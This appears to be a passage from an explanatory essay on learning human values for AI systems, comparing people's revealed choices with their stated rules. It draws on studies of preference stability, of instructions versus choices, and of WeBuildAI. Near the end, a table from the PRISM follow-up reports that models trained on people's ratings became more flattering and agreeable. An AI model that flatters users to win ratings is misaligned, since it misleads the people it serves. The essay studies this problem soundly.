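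The choices suggested that people wanted cars to favour some lives over others, for example the young over the old. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray challenged this by letting people answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Most people chose that option when the groups differed in age, gender or social status.

A forced choice can hide such a view. Suppose 80% of people think a car should ignore age, and the other 20% want it to spare the young. If the 80% have to choose between young and old and split evenly, sparing the young wins by 60% to 40%. A developer would conclude that the public wants cars to favour the young, even though most people want cars to ignore age.

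The equal option may also appeal to people who just want to avoid a horrible decision. Someone can sincerely believe that a car should ignore age and still feel that a child's death is worse. A developer can learn more about the rule people want from the equal option, and can learn from the forced choice which outcome they prefer if that rule isn't available.

In a study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, people had to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

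When almost everyone agreed on a pair, individuals were also consistent, picking their usual patient about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they went against their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. Any two of a person's answers to the same controversial pair in that study would have conflicted about 20% of the time, close to the 21% that Mitic and colleagues found when they repeated pairs of AI values.

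Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer when they went against their usual choice, and they hardly ever used a button that let them take back a decision. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how highly each person valued each patient, and found that people wavered more when they valued the two patients similarly. This fits the view that people construct their preferences mainly when the options are nearly equal. But part of the relationship is automatic, because the estimates came from the same choices, and someone who wavers between two patients will appear to value them similarly.

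Such changes matter to anyone who builds an AI system from a single survey. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and used the models to decide millions of new cases. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the cases, slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Models trained on choices that perfectly followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%, so limited data explains about half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

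### Evidence that choices are the better guide

Sometimes the stated rule is plainly incomplete. A participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had probably forgotten about universities, and few developers would think the written rule was what the participant really wanted.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) measured how much people lose by relying on their own instructions. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a person's choices, and another was given only their instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

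The copy given a person's past choices was right 74% of the time and the copy given their written instructions 71%, a difference of less than half a question per person. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. About half of the people were more predictable from their choices, a quarter were more predictable from their instructions, and the rest showed no difference. Instructions written by an AI that had faced the same task worked about as well as the choices, so the main problem was that people struggled to write good instructions, not that words can't express what they want.

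The test also favoured choices, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Written instructions might do better in a situation unlike any the person had faced before. The experiment did not test whether people would stand by their choices after thinking about them.

Another approach is to let people decide which account of their priorities is more accurate. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues did this in WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends donated food to organisations that need it. Stakeholders wrote rules for deciding who should get a donation, and chose between pairs of possible recipients so that software could learn a model of their priorities. They then compared their rules with the model. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) explains that the stakeholders included donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, and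 that the models used factors such as travel time and local poverty. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the data contain 45 paired choices from each of 19 people.

This gives stakeholders a say in how a system represents them, but they may not pick the model that best predicts their decisions. Ellis and Huang asked people whether an AI should act on their past choices or on their instructions, and the participants picked the more accurate option no more often than chance. A stakeholder might also have a good reason to reject an accurate model. For example, someone who notices that they keep favouring nearby organisations may prefer a rule that corrects the habit.

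### Evidence that choices reward length and flattery

In the 2026 follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on people's ratings. They trained one version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, on everyone's ratings from 2023 and another that also adapted to each person. A third version had no extra training but received a written profile of the user. The returning participants then chose between first answers from these three versions and the original, without knowing which was which. They picked the individually adapted version 32% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28%, the original 22% and the one with the profile 18%.

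Length explains much of the apparent advantage of choices over descriptions. The trained versions wrote longer answers, and the version with the profile wrote the shortest. If four answers were otherwise equally appealing, making one of them 100 characters longer would raise its chance of being chosen from 25% to about 34%. After the researchers accounted for length, the advantage from training on everyone's ratings shrank considerably, and the profile no longer significantly reduced a model's chance of being chosen. Some profiles also summarised people's past ratings, so the comparison didn't test stated priorities alone.

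Training also changed the style of the answers. Another language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for several traits, and the researchers estimated how much each trait added to people's ratings, holding length constant. Multiplying the change in a trait's score by its estimated effect on ratings gives a rough idea of how much that trait helped the trained models.

| Trait | Increase after training | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Contribution to the rating |
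|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

People rewarded flattery, but specific content contributed about twice as much to the higher ratings. The trained models were therefore both more useful and more flattering, and a developer who looked only at the ratings could not tell the two apart. The calculation assumes that the traits caused the higher ratings, which the study didn't test by changing one trait at a time.

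A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily superficial either. The PRISM researchers told the original models to use no more than 50 words, and at that length an extra sentence may contain something the reader needs. Bansal and colleagues found no such preference in their data, where the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. If length preferences follow a bell curve, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers.

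There is less evidence that people would reject these qualities on reflection than that they reward them. In the follow-up, Kirk and colleagues showed people their own 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, and 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, even though the share using AI every day had risen from 5% to 32% over the two years. But the researchers didn't show people the flattering answers they had chosen, point out the flattery and ask whether they still preferred those answers.
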